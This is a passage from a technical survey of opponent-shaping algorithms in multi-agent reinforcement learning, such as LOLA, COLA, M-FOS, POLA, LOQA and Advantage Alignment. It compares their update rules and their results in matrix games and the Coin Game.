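| 1.5 | 3.25 | 14.5 | 0.107 |

LOLA is slightly faster at low rates but diverges above about 0.87. At 1.5, it moves away from the equilibrium much faster than naive learners do. SOS doesn't help, because the factor at α = 1.5 is 3.8 even with the shaping term switched off. The consistent rule converges at every rate, and does so faster as the rate rises.

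LOLA overshoots because the part of its step that points towards the equilibrium grows with α², no matter how far away the equilibrium is. A consistent agent also accounts for the correction its opponent is about to make. As α grows, the consistent agent's step approaches −x, which would take it exactly to the equilibrium.

Convergence at every rate does not always benefit the agents. The convergent rule in the Tandem game also has this property, but the agents' average loss after convergence is 2α, so a higher α leads them more reliably to a worse outcome.

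### The 2022 experiments

Willi and colleagues first checked whether COLA's networks satisfied the equations. The table compares the networks' consistency losses with those of higher-order LOLA (sixth order in the Tandem game, fourth order elsewhere). A loss of zero means perfect agreement.

| Game | Low α | Higher-order LOLA | COLA | High α | Higher-order LOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
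| Tandem | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 | 131,072 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Matching pennies | 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 6.56 | 0.002 |
| Ultimatum | 0.1 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Chicken | 0.01 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0005 | 1 | 46,637 | 0.01 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.03 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.16 | 1 | 381 | 1.06 |

The Tandem result is nearly perfect because the solution is linear, and the network, a single layer of eight ReLU units, can represent a linear function exactly. In the other games, the recursion is more accurate than COLA at low rates, so COLA is useful mainly at high rates, where the recursion fails.

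In the Tandem game, COLA and eighth-order LOLA reached similar outcomes at low rates, and neither stayed on the line of stable fixed points. At a rate of 1, LOLA, SOS and eighth-order LOLA diverged while COLA converged, as the algebra predicts. Competitive gradient descent also converged.

In matching pennies, agents played a single round, and each controlled one number, the log-odds of showing heads. At a rate of 10, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge, while COLA converged faster than at lower rates. Willi and colleagues also compared COLA networks trained for 800 steps, COLA networks trained for 80,000 steps, and several orders of LOLA. The agents' losses tended to fluctuate less during learning when the update rule was more consistent.

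In the Ultimatum game, player 1 has $10 and offers either an equal split or $8 for itself and $2 for player 2. Player 2 always accepts the equal split but can reject the unequal one, which leaves both with nothing. At low rates, every algorithm ended with the unequal split. At a high rate, only COLA consistently reached the equal split.

Rejecting an offer of $2 costs player 2 money, so its own gradient always points towards accepting. Player 2 can gain from rejecting only by influencing player 1's learning, and that influence grows with the look-ahead rate α. If both players start at 50 per cent, a Taylor LOLA player 2 begins to learn rejection once α exceeds about 0.47. Willi and colleagues describe the equal split as socially desirable, but the total is $10 whether or not the split is equal. One could equally describe the outcome as player 2 winning the contest to shape the other player.

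In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1. If they crash, each loses 100. At a rate of 0.5, Taylor LOLA and SOS agents crashed. COLA agents swerved, but so did agents that used exact LOLA, higher-order LOLA or competitive gradient descent, so consistency does not explain why the COLA agents avoided a crash.

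This was the only game in which exact and Taylor LOLA behaved differently, and a short calculation suggests why. If both drivers start with a 50 per cent probability of going straight, a naive step at this rate cuts the other driver's probability to about 0.2 per cent. The Taylor approximation extends the initial slope in a straight line and predicts a fall of about 153 percentage points. That is about three times the largest possible fall, so a Taylor LOLA agent greatly overestimates the benefit of going straight.

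In the iterated prisoner's dilemma with a rate of 0.03, every algorithm defected. At a rate of 1, COLA agents came close to the lowest possible total loss, while fourth-order LOLA diverged. Willi and colleagues write in their introduction that LOLA finds tit-for-tat and COLA does not. But in their results they describe COLA's strategy as qualitatively similar to tit-for-tat, though noisier, and their conference slides also call it similar. These descriptions can both be true if the agents mostly reciprocated, but with some noise.

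LOLA and SOS found tit-for-tat just as often with a wrong model of the opponent, so this cooperation can't be credited to consistency. COLA's consistency loss of 1.06 is also far from zero, and at a rate of 0.03 its loss was about 80 times that of plain LOLA. The game has ten parameters instead of two, so random samples cover the region much more thinly, and the networks had only three layers of 16 units. It is still unknown how two truly consistent agents would play the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

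### Existence and scale

Willi and colleagues left open whether the consistency equations have solutions in general, and how to extend COLA to large neural networks or to more than two agents. There has been little work on these questions since.

The closest results concern an older idea from economics, the conjectural variation, which is a firm's belief about how a rival will respond to its own choice. *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium* (Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues, 2023) studies two players who each choose the best action given such a belief. The beliefs are consistent if each player's actual response matches what the other expects. This notion of consistency is related to COLA's, but it applies to actions that players optimise fully, not to small learning steps, so there is no look-ahead rate.

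For games with quadratic losses and linear beliefs, Calderone and colleagues reduced the problem to a pair of matrix equations. They gave conditions for a unique stable solution and a way to calculate it, and noted that even these simple games may have no solution. When each player controls a single number, there are typically two candidate solutions. If the players keep revising their beliefs to match each other's current responses, they approach one candidate and move away from the other, much as higher-order LOLA does with the two linear rules in the Tandem game.

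The Tandem game has no solution of this kind. Suppose agent 1 believes y will change by L for every unit it adds to x. Its best choice then satisfies (1 + L)(x + y) = 1, so it lowers x by one unit whenever y rises by one. Agent 2, if its belief is correct, must therefore expect x to change by −1 for every unit it adds to y. By symmetry L must also be −1, but the condition then becomes 0 = 1, which is impossible. This fits the earlier calculation, because a very large look-ahead rate approximates full optimisation, and the average loss of 2α then grows without limit.

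*Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes that in more complicated games, such as markets with two firms and quadratic marginal costs, there may be no consistent polynomial beliefs.

*Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) points out that a LOLA agent models its opponent incorrectly and also ignores its own next step, since it evaluates its loss after only the opponent has moved. COLA corrects only the first mistake. The paper proposes equations that account for every agent's step, and notes that a network can be trained to satisfy them using COLA's method.

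In the Tandem game, this further correction would change little. With linear update rules and α = 0.1, the agents would settle at x + y = 1.153, and their average loss would fall from 0.2 to about 0.18. Both sets of equations account for only one future update. Cooijmans and colleagues later trained agents on the discounted sum of their results over many future updates.

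## Learning to shape by trial and error over many updates

LOLA and COLA calculate how to influence another learner, but an agent can also learn this by trial and error. It plays against a learner for the whole of that learner's training, sees how well it did, and tries again with a slightly different approach. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, an algorithm based on this idea. "Model-free" means that the agent learns from results alone, without a formula for how its opponent updates.

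### The meta-game

M-FOS treats the whole course of learning as a game in its own right, the meta-game. A single move in the meta-game lasts for a full episode of the original game, such as one iterated prisoner's dilemma, and the other agent updates its policy between moves. For agent 1, the meta-game has these parts:

- The state is the pair of policies, θ₁ and θ₂, that the agents used in the last episode.
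- The move is agent 1's policy for the next episode, which can be quite unlike its previous one.
- The reward is agent 1's result in that episode, here its loss L₁ with the sign reversed.
- The transition is agent 2's learning update, which replaces θ₂ with a new value.

Agent 1 picks its moves with a meta-policy, a neural network with weights w that reads the state and outputs a policy. Its goal is to minimise its total loss over a meta-episode of T episodes. Lu and colleagues set T to 100 in the matrix games and 16 in the Coin Game. Training goes as follows:

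1. Give the meta-policy random weights w.
2. Begin a meta-episode by giving both agents fresh policies.
3. Play one episode and record it.
4. Let agent 2 update its policy with its own learning algorithm.
5. Let the meta-policy choose agent 1's next policy.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the meta-episode ends.
7. Adjust w to reduce agent 1's total loss, and return to step 2.

Step 2 erases everything agent 2 has learned, while agent 1 keeps w. Agent 1 therefore repeatedly faces the same kind of learner starting from scratch. For step 7, Lu and colleagues used either PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes successful moves more likely, or a genetic algorithm, which mutates the best of many candidate networks. Neither method differentiates through agent 2's update, so neither requires higher derivatives or knowledge of agent 2's learning rule, its loss function or a look-ahead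 rate.

M-FOS only partly removes the need for the other agent's parameters. In the matrix games, the meta-policy takes both agents' five probabilities as input. In the Coin Game, where the policies are neural networks, it instead takes recordings of the last batch of episodes, although Lee and colleagues point out that these include both players' rewards. M-FOS also adds the requirement that the opponent start learning from scratch thousands of times, which a simulated opponent can do but a real one is unlikely to.

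### What a longer view is worth

LOLA looks one update ahead. The Tandem game, in which agent 1's loss is (x + y)² − 2x, shows how much an agent can gain by looking further. Suppose that agent 2 is a naive learner, that agent 1 can choose x freely in every episode, and that n episodes remain after the current one. With s = x + y, agent 1's loss is

(s − 1)² − 1 + 2y

If agent 1 pushes s above 1 by an amount e, it pays e² now. Agent 2 responds by lowering y by 2αe, which saves agent 1 4αe in each of the n remaining episodes. The best push is therefore

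e = 2αn

At α = 0.1, an agent that looks one episode ahead pushes by 0.2. An agent with 99 episodes left pushes by 19.8, then by 0.2 less each episode. These numbers are extreme because losses in the Tandem game have no lower limit. Losses in the prisoner's dilemma do have one, but the advantage is still large. Against a naive learner, M-FOS had an average loss of 0.51, compared with 1.30 for LOLA.

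### Do two M-FOS agents escape the regress?

Lu and colleagues argue that two M-FOS agents can train against each other without infinite regress. This is correct as a claim about computation. In higher-order LOLA, the formula for agent 1's update contains agent 2's update, which contains a lower-order version of agent 1's. An M-FOS agent instead adjusts its weights according to the losses it actually incurred, without such a formula, and this takes the same amount of computation however sophisticated its opponent is.

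But the problem that LOLA was meant to solve recurs one level up. When agent 1 adjusts its weights w₁ in step 7, it treats agent 2's weights w₂ as fixed, even though agent 2 is adjusting them at the same time. Two M-FOS agents are therefore naive learners of meta-policies. M-FOS stops at this level, although one could correct the problem with a larger game in which each move is a whole meta-episode, and then correct that game in the same way.

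Naive learners of meta-policies can get stuck in mutual defection, just as naive learners of policies can. Suppose Bob's meta-policy chooses "always defect" whatever happened before. Alice can't influence him, so her best meta-policy is to always defect too, and the pair is in equilibrium. The meta-game adds better equilibria but does not remove this one. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that independent learning in such games is unstable and depends heavily on where it starts.

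Stopping the regress early probably does less harm in M-FOS than in LOLA. A LOLA agent relies on its false prediction at every step of play. An M-FOS agent's weights stay fixed once training ends, so its opponent can't mispredict any further learning at that level. If training has settled, neither agent can do better against the other's actual behavior by making small changes to its own weights.

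### Starting with naive learners

Lu and colleagues used a training schedule to choose the starting point. An M-FOS agent faces a naive learner with probability λ and another M-FOS agent otherwise. At first λ is 1, so the agent learns to shape naive learners. The researchers then lower λ to 0, slowly enough for the agent to keep playing almost optimally against the current mix of opponents. By the time M-FOS agents mostly face each other, they have already learned to change a partner's behaviour.

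The schedule borrows from the tracing procedure that the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten devised for choosing among equilibria. In that procedure, players begin with a shared guess about how everyone will behave and revise their strategies until they agree. M-FOS uses the naive learner as its initial guess. This is a reasonable choice, but the theory doesn't require it, and a different guess might lead to a different equilibrium.

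The table gives each algorithm's average loss per round when it plays against itself. The figures come from Lu and colleagues, who ran each experiment ten times.

| Both agents | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | 1.09 | 85.96 | 0.00 |
| M-FOS | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the M-FOS agents mostly ended up playing tit-for-tat. In Chicken, where each driver loses 100 in a crash, the LOLA agents nearly always crashed and the M-FOS agents avoided crashing. Cooijmans and colleagues got the same two M-FOS results when they reran the original code with 30 trained models. But their own LOLA agents, which used a much lower learning rate, lost only 1.64 on average in Chicken, so the LOLA crashes in the table depend partly on the learning rate. In the Coin Game, two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 and two PPO agents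 scored 4.25.

Lee and colleagues' 2026 replication supports the prisoner's dilemma result. M-FOS agents trained with the schedule earned an average reward of 2.988, compared with 3 for full cooperation. M-FOS agents that had trained only against naive learners had among the lowest scores when paired with themselves. The Coin Game result is less secure because, with the original code, training with the schedule passed the replication test in only one of three runs.

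The schedule may work because it provides a variety of opponents, not because naive learners are special. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that read the whole episode so far and had no separate meta-policy. These agents learned to cooperate with each other when they spent half their episodes against randomly chosen memory-one policies, but ended in mutual defection when they trained only against another learner. Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation doesn't require a strict division between naive learners, which update often, and meta-learners, which update rarely.

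Lee and colleagues also mix partners from the start in their method, DUOS, which learns an update rule instead of a meta-policy. DUOS plays 40 per cent of its training games against a copy of itself, 40 per cent against naive learners, and the rest against partners that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Two copies later cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. This is weak evidence that self-interest leads to cooperation, though, because when training against a copy, each agent received credit for the average of both agents' results.

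### Meta-Value Learning

An M-FOS agent can switch to a completely different policy between episodes. The agents in Cooijmans and colleagues' Meta-Value Learning, or MeVa, still take small gradient steps, but they follow the gradient of a different function. Each agent descends its meta-value, a weighted average of its losses over all future learning steps. If θ stands for both agents' parameters, agent i's meta-value satisfies

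Vᵢ(θ) = (1 − γ)Lᵢ(θ) + γVᵢ(θ′)

where θ′ holds the parameters after every agent j has taken the step −α∇ⱼVⱼ(θ). The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future and is separate from the discount factor of the game itself. Setting γ = 0 gives naive learning.

LOLA evaluates an agent's loss after an imagined step by a naive opponent. The meta-value instead depends on the steps the agents will really take, because they take those steps by following the meta-value. The method is self-consistent in this sense. The meta-value also accounts for an agent's own future steps, which COLA ignores, and it extends over many updates.

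As in COLA, the unknown function appears on both sides of the equation, so Cooijmans and colleagues train a neural network to satisfy it:

1. Start from random policies, and let the agents learn for a number of steps by following the gradient of the network's current estimate.
2. At each step, compare the estimate for the current parameters with (1 − γ) times the current loss plus γ times the estimate for the next parameters.
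3. Change the network's weights to reduce the squared difference, and repeat.

The network outputs one number per agent, whereas COLA's networks output whole updates and M-FOS outputs whole policies. If the opponent uses another algorithm, the agent trains on the steps the opponent actually takes.

Self-consistency describes the exact solution, but training may not reach it. Cooijmans and colleagues note that this kind of learning has no general guarantee of convergence when agents' interests partly conflict. The results also depended heavily on practical details. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents followed their ordinary gradient plus a learned correction for the future, because the plain method struggled to get started. When the researchers trained the network for a single value of γ instead of a range, the agents defected. With all the refinements, two MeVa agents reached an average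 loss of 1.05.

### When foresight helps and when it hurts

Cooijmans and colleagues tested foresight on Letcher's Logistic Game, in which each agent controls a single number. The game has two stable fixed points, and both agents prefer the same one. Naive learners go to whichever is closer. LOLA reaches the better point from slightly more starting positions. Second-order LOLA reaches it from more still, but becomes unstable near the origin. COLA improves on both, although it overshoots the better point at high look-ahead rates. With γ above 0.9, MeVa agents reached the better point from every starting position tested.

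In the Tandem game, foresight has the opposite effect. If both agents use MeVa, a quadratic function solves the meta-value equation, and the agents come to rest where

x + y = 1 + 2αγA/(1 − γ), with A = (1 − γ) + γA(1 − 4αA)²

The equation for A has more than one solution, but the smallest positive one gives agents that converge. The table shows where they settle when α = 0.1, based on calculation rather than experiment.

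| γ | Sum at rest | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 3.13 | 6.64 |

For comparison, two Taylor LOLA agents have an average loss of 0.44, and two agents using COLA's consistent rule have 0.20. As with COLA's consistent rule, an agent that pushes keeps part of its advantage permanently. The more the agents care about the future, the more they value this advantage and the harder they push. Their forecasts are perfectly accurate throughout. Cooijmans and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like LOLA, doesn't preserve the equilibria of the original game.

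For small games, MeVa trains in about five minutes on one graphics processor. But its network takes the complete parameters of both agents as input, which is ten numbers in the prisoner's dilemma and far too many if the policies are neural networks.

### Shaper and the two kinds of memory

For the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues split M-FOS into two recurrent networks. One network read the previous episodes and produced a vector that stayed fixed for the next episode. The other chose the actions, using that vector as an extra input, and lost its memory at the end of each episode. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2024), Khan, Willi and colleagues found this division unnecessary. Their method, Shaper, uses a single recurrent network that chooses the actions and keeps its memory until the end of the meta-episode.

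Khan and colleagues distinguish two things such a network can remember. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, and an agent needs it to answer defection with defection. Context is what has happened across all episodes of the meta-episode. It shows how the opponent's policy is changing, and so how the opponent learns.

The network's weights change only between meta-episodes. Khan and colleagues trained them with evolution strategies, which try many random variations of the weights and then move towards the variations that did best. In their larger games, this method also worked far better than reinforcement learning for training M-FOS.

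One test of the value of context used a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent stopped learning after two episodes. From then on, shaping the opponent was pointless, and the best response was to exploit its fixed policy. Shaper adapted by defecting against opponents whatever policy they had settled on, and its average loss was 0.8. An agent without context did not change its behavior and had a loss of 1.25.

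Another experiment used matching pennies and wiped Shaper's memory after every episode, which left it with history but no context. (The paper's table labels this agent as lacking history, but the experiment's description shows that it lacked context.) When episodes lasted two rounds, the agent without context broke even, while the full Shaper won 0.5 points per round. When episodes lasted 100 rounds, both won 0.5 points per round. In a long episode, an agent can work out its opponent's current policy from play, so it has less need to remember earlier episodes.

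An opponent often learns from many games played in parallel, while each copy of the shaping agent sees only one of them. Khan and colleagues also examined averaging the copies' memories, which gives each copy information about the whole batch. Earlier work had done this without discussing it. Averaging sped up M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma but made no significant difference to M-FOS in matching pennies, or to Shaper in either game.

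In the Coin Game, Khan and colleagues found that the Good Shepherd, a competing method whose network has no memory, did about as well as Shaper. An agent can often tell from the current board what the players have just done. For example, if both players and a coin share a square, one of them has almost certainly just taken a coin that wasn't theirs. Good results in the Coin Game are therefore poor evidence that an agent can remember and reciprocate. Khan and colleagues moved to larger grid games in which players see only part of the board and collect coins that determine how they will play a matrix game when they meet. Garcia Segura and colleagues have since run shaping experiments with language-model agents.

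### The cost of practice

Trial and error needs an enormous amount of experience. In Lee and colleagues' replication, M-FOS agents needed about 2.8 million meta-episodes to learn to cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Khan and colleagues trained Shaper for the same game with 1,000 candidate networks in each of 5,000 generations. Each meta-episode had 100 episodes of 100 rounds, so training a network with 1,104 parameters took at least 50 billion rounds. Training on their grid version of the prisoner's dilemma took about five days on eight GPUs.

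Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, derived an upper bound on the experience required. They replaced the continuous range of policies with a grid and used a learning algorithm that assumes the best about any move it has not yet tried often enough. If the original game has k combinations of state and action, n agents and a grid spacing of λ, the number of meta-game steps before the agent plays almost optimally grows at most in proportion to

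(2√(nk)/λ + 1)²ⁿᵏ × (2√k/λ + 1)ᵏ

The bound grows exponentially with both the size of the game and the number of agents. With memory-one policies, the prisoner's dilemma has five states and two actions, so k = 10. Even on a very coarse grid with λ = 1, the expression is about 10⁴⁸. M-FOS learns with millions of meta-episodes, so the bound is far too high to predict how much training a real run needs, but it is still a reason to doubt that the method will scale easily.

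Fung and colleagues could test their theory only in single-round matching pennies, and only after simplifying the algorithm further, because the full version needed too much memory. For an agent that sees the last h actions, the theory predicts that the number of episodes needed to converge grows 16-fold each time h rises by one. They report convergence after roughly 16³, 16⁴ and 16⁴ episodes for h = 2, 3 and 4, which matches the prediction from h = 2 to 3 but not from 3 to 4. Their analysis covers only the shaping of a naive learner and leaves self-play for future work.

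### More than two agents

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended Shaper to games with three to five players. A single Shaper among naive learners usually raised the group's total payoff, and in most games it did so by more than a LOLA agent. The advantage shrank as the number of players grew, and was smallest in games where cooperation benefits players only if a majority cooperates.

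The effect of adding Shapers depended on how many players had to cooperate. In Snowdrift, where one player has to clear a road that everybody uses, adding Shapers helped the group settle which naive learner would do the work. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff was highest when about a third of the players were Shapers. Beyond that, the Shapers exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily.

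Two Shapers in a group of three coordinated in a stag hunt and a "tragedy of the commons" game, both of which require a majority to cooperate. One Shaper cooperated and the other defected. Larger groups failed to coordinate, even though the training method favoured teamwork. Souly and colleagues evolved the Shapers in fixed groups and kept the most successful groups, so a Shaper's chance of surviving into the next generation depended on its partners as well as itself.

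## Replacing the assumed gradient step: proximal updates, best responses and action values

M-FOS and Shaper use no model of the other agent, but they need a very large amount of training. Other researchers kept an explicit model and replaced LOLA's inaccurate assumption that the other agent takes a single naive gradient step.

### One policy, different updates

A gradient step depends on how a policy is parameterised as well as on what the policy does. In the earlier example, Bob cooperates with probability y, and Alice moves towards tit-for-tat only if her look-ahead rate α exceeds 0.125. Suppose Bob instead adjusts a number z, with y = z/2. His behaviour is the same, but the slope of his loss in z is half the slope in y, and a step in z moves y by half that step's size. The same α therefore changes his behaviour a quarter as much, and Alice's threshold rises to 0.5. At α = 0.3, she moves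 towards tit-for-tat if Bob adjusts y and towards defection if he adjusts z.

A different look-ahead rate would fix that example, but not every case. Zhao and colleagues rewrote the five log-odds of a memory-one policy so that one parameter set the log-odds of cooperating after the other agent had exploited the learner, and the learner subtracted twice that parameter from the other four log-odds. Every policy was still available, but a step towards retaliation now made the agent more cooperative in all other situations. With these parameters, LOLA never found tit-for-tat, which it reliably finds with the usual five.

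In another experiment, two neural networks started with the same architecture and policy but different weights. After a single LOLA update, their policies were very different. So when an agent infers its opponent's policy from play, its update depends on which parameters it assigns to that policy.

### Proximal LOLA

Like competitive gradient descent, proximal LOLA (POLA) treats an update as minimising a loss plus a penalty for moving far. But it uses the full loss, and it penalises changes in the policy's action probabilities instead of its parameters. Let D(π, π′) measure how much two policies differ. If agent 1 switches to a candidate policy π₁′, it expects agent 2 to respond with

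R(π₁′) = the π₂′ that minimises L₂(π₁′, π₂′) + c₂D(π₂, π₂′)

and it therefore chooses

the π₁′ that minimises L₁(π₁′, R(π₁′)) + c₁D(π₁, π₁′)

The constants c₁ and c₂ control how far each policy can move. Neither expression contains the parameters, so two parameterizations of the same policies lead to the same new policies, provided each minimum is unique. Replacing both losses with linear approximations, and D with the squared distance between parameters, gives LOLA again.

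POLA changes the size and direction of the predicted step, but the predicted agent is still naive, since it treats agent 1's new policy as fixed. When two POLA agents play each other, each therefore wrongly models the other as naive, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. COLA's update rules are mutually consistent but, unlike POLA's, depend on how the policies are parameterized.

Solving the nested problem exactly is usually intractable. When the losses can be computed from formulas, a version called outer POLA predicts an ordinary gradient step for agent 2, then repeats gradient steps on agent 1's penalised loss until they converge. When agents must estimate losses from play, POLA-DiCE uses a fixed number of gradient steps for each minimisation and differentiates through all of agent 2's steps. Every step needs new episodes, so the method requires many of them.

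Zhao and colleagues compared POLA with LOLA in 2022. They first used the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory and varied the benefit of cooperating. LOLA with neural networks failed when the benefit was small. Outer POLA found tit-for-tat whether the policy was represented by five numbers or a network, and it kept most of its success with the rewritten log-odds. In ten runs per method with recurrent networks that saw the whole history of play, LOLA agents often learned to always defect, while POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and defected against an opponent that always defected. In the Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the maximum cooperative score of 1/3 per step, and did only slightly worse when they had to infer each other's policies.

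### Best Response Shaping

POLA looks only a few learning steps ahead, so an opponent that optimises for longer might exploit it. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, tested this with a tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game against a fixed policy and picks the best move. Against POLA agents in the Coin Game, the search scored more by sometimes defecting than it would have by always cooperating.

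The BRS method assumes an opponent that has finished learning. Agent 2 plays whichever policy minimises L₂ against agent 1's current policy, and agent 1 minimises its own loss given that response. Economists call agent 1 the leader and agent 2 the follower.

Computing a full best response at every update would be too slow, so BRS trains a neural network, the "detective", to approximate one:

1. The detective estimates how agent 1 would behave from the current state. For each action available to it, it simulates taking that action and then playing at random for a few steps, and records the average result.
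2. It uses these results, along with the state, to choose its action. It learns by playing against many past versions of agent 1, with some noise added to their parameters.
3. Agent 1 plays against the detective and updates with a policy gradient that has one extra term, the gradient of the log-probability of the detective's action with respect to agent 1's own parameters.

The extra term exists because the detective's action depends on agent 1's policy, so agent 1 can shape the response without differentiating through any learning step.

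Two BRS agents can't both be right, because each expects to lead and the other to follow. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned to defect first and then copy the other agent's last move. A patient follower would respond by cooperating, but two copies of this policy defect in every round. The same problem is starker in the tree search, which has to simulate its opponent's policy before it can move. Two tree searches would simulate each other without end, and Aghajohari and colleagues left that match out of their results.

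They solved the problem by adding a second objective, the agent's loss when it plays against an exact copy of itself. They proved that in symmetric games, minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the sum of both players' losses. With this term, BRS agents learned tit-for-tat. The cooperation between BRS agents is therefore weak evidence about how self-interested agents behave, because part of the training rewarded cooperation directly.

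The Coin Game results are more informative about how BRS agents treat others. The table shows average scores per step, where higher is better.

| | With a copy of itself | Against an agent that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.34 | −0.31 |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| BRS | 0.33 | −0.11 |

The tree search always cooperated with BRS agents, so cooperation was close to the best response to them. POLA agents resisted constant defection better than BRS agents did. POLA's score with itself is lower than Zhao and colleagues reported, although this comparison used their code. That score is an average over six training runs with very different results. Two runs produced exploitative agents that could not cooperate with themselves, and four produced more cooperative agents that others could exploit. BRS had only three runs, each taking 48 hours on a graphics processor.

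### Action values instead of learning steps

LOQA replaces the trained detective with a formula. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, assume that the other agent prefers actions with better expected results. Let Q₂(s, b) be the total future loss that agent 2 expects after taking action b in state s. LOQA assumes that agent 2 chooses b with a probability proportional to

exp(−Q₂(s, b))

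If one action has an expected loss 1 lower than another, agent 2 is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to choose it. Agent 1's policy affects Q₂ because it determines what happens after agent 2 acts. If agent 1 defects more often after agent 2 defects, agent 2's expected loss from defecting rises, and the formula immediately gives defection a lower probability. Agent 1 can use the derivative of that probability to shape agent 2, without predicting an update or computing a second derivative.

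The update also uses the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. The advantage A₁ of a round's actions is agent 1's expected total loss before the actions, minus its expected total loss once they are known. It is positive when the round went better for agent 1 than expected. An ordinary policy gradient moves agent 1's parameters along A₁∇₁log π₁(a). LOQA moves them along

A₁[∇₁log π₁(a) + ∇₁log π̂₂(b)]

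where a and b are the two agents' actions and π̂₂ is the assumed policy of agent 2. This has the same form as the BRS update, but costs about as much to compute as an ordinary policy gradient.

Two LOQA agents would be broadly right about each other, since both learn to favour actions with lower expected losses, but they would be wrong about retaliation. Suppose both play exact tit-for-tat and one defects by accident. The other then has an average loss of 1 if it forgives and about 1.47 if it retaliates. With a discount factor of 0.96, the formula gives retaliation a probability below one in 100,000, but a tit-for-tat player always retaliates. Each agent would therefore fail to predict the retaliation that makes cooperation worthwhile.

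LOQA agents learned to reciprocate despite the error. In the Coin Game they scored 0.3 with each other, compared with 0.35 for full cooperation, and they scored −0.05 against constant defection. Training took two hours, compared with eight for POLA. Aghajohari and colleagues then enlarged the grid, which makes retaliation harder to discover because a player needs several moves to reach a coin. All three LOQA runs met a strict standard for reciprocity on every grid up to 6×6, and two of the three met it at 7×7. No POLA or M-FOS run met it on any grid larger than 3×3. POLA and M-FOS kept the settings published for the small grid, while LOQA got larger batches, so some of the gap may come from tuning.

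In the prisoner's dilemma, long training made the agents less likely to retaliate, because once they nearly always cooperated, they saw few defections to learn from. LOQA also needs a discrete set of actions, and it can't shape an opponent that doesn't choose actions based on their value.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplify LOQA further. They keep its assumption about the other agent but ignore the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Opponent shaping then becomes a change to a single number in the ordinary policy gradient. Agent 1 replaces its advantage in round t, A₁(t), with

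A₁\*(t) = A₁(t) + κγ · [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …] · A₂(t)

where the sum runs back to the first round. The parts work as follows:

- A₁(t) is agent 1's own advantage, which is all that a naive learner uses.
- The sum in brackets measures how well earlier rounds went for agent 1, with more weight on recent ones. The discount factor γ sets how fast the weight falls.
- A₂(t) measures how good this round's actions are for agent 2.
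- κ sets the strength of shaping. In the derivation it measures how strongly agent 2 favours better actions, but in practice researchers tune it.

The product appears because agent 1 benefits when agent 2 repeats actions that helped agent 1. Agent 2 is more likely to repeat an action if good results follow it, and agent 1 can supply those results later. The extra term therefore favours actions that help agent 2 when past rounds have gone well for agent 1, and actions that hurt agent 2 when they have gone badly.

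For a numerical example, suppose Alice and Bob each cooperate at random half the time, so each expects a loss of 1.5 per round. If Alice cooperates, her average advantage is −0.5 and Bob's is +1. If she defects, hers is +0.5 and Bob's is −1. By the same reasoning, Bob's choice in round 1 gives Alice an average advantage of +1 if he cooperated and −1 if he defected. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.96, her modified advantages in round 2 are

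| Bob in round 1 | Alice cooperates in round 2 | Alice defects in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | −0.5 + 0.92 = 0.42 | 0.5 − 0.92 = −0.42 |
| Defected | −0.5 − 0.92 = −1.42 | 0.5 + 0.92 = 1.42 |

Alice learns to cooperate after Bob cooperates and to defect after he defects. If κ is below about 0.54, she learns to defect in both cases, much as a LOLA agent does when its look-ahead rate is too low.

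Alice's advantage varies within these averages. It was 0.5 if both cooperated in round 1 and 1.5 if she defected while Bob cooperated, so the formula has the odd effect of rewarding Bob more for a round in which Alice exploited him than for one in which both cooperated.

### How Advantage Alignment relates to other methods

Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term differs from Advantage Alignment's only by a factor that gives less weight to actions agent 2 was already almost certain to take. Two copies of Advantage Alignment are therefore right or wrong about each other in much the same way as two LOQA agents.

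They also present a theorem that LOLA multiplies advantages in a similar way, but the proof assumes that the gradients of the log-probabilities of all actions are perpendicular, which is impossible because probabilities must sum to 1. The proof also expands the term in which agent 1 responds to agent 2's predicted step instead of the shaping term. Swapping the agents' roles would give a similar product for the shaping term, so the resemblance is plausible but unproven.

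According to a third theorem, Advantage Alignment leaves every Nash equilibrium unchanged. This is true for equilibria without randomness, where nothing unexpected happens and all advantages are zero. It can fail when agents randomise. In Chicken, for example, it is an equilibrium for each driver to go straight one time in a hundred, whatever happened before. A driver whose opponent has just gone straight then has a negative recent advantage, and swerving would still help the opponent, so the extra term lowers the driver's probability of swerving. Where the theorem does hold, the result is not entirely desirable, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium and is left unchanged.
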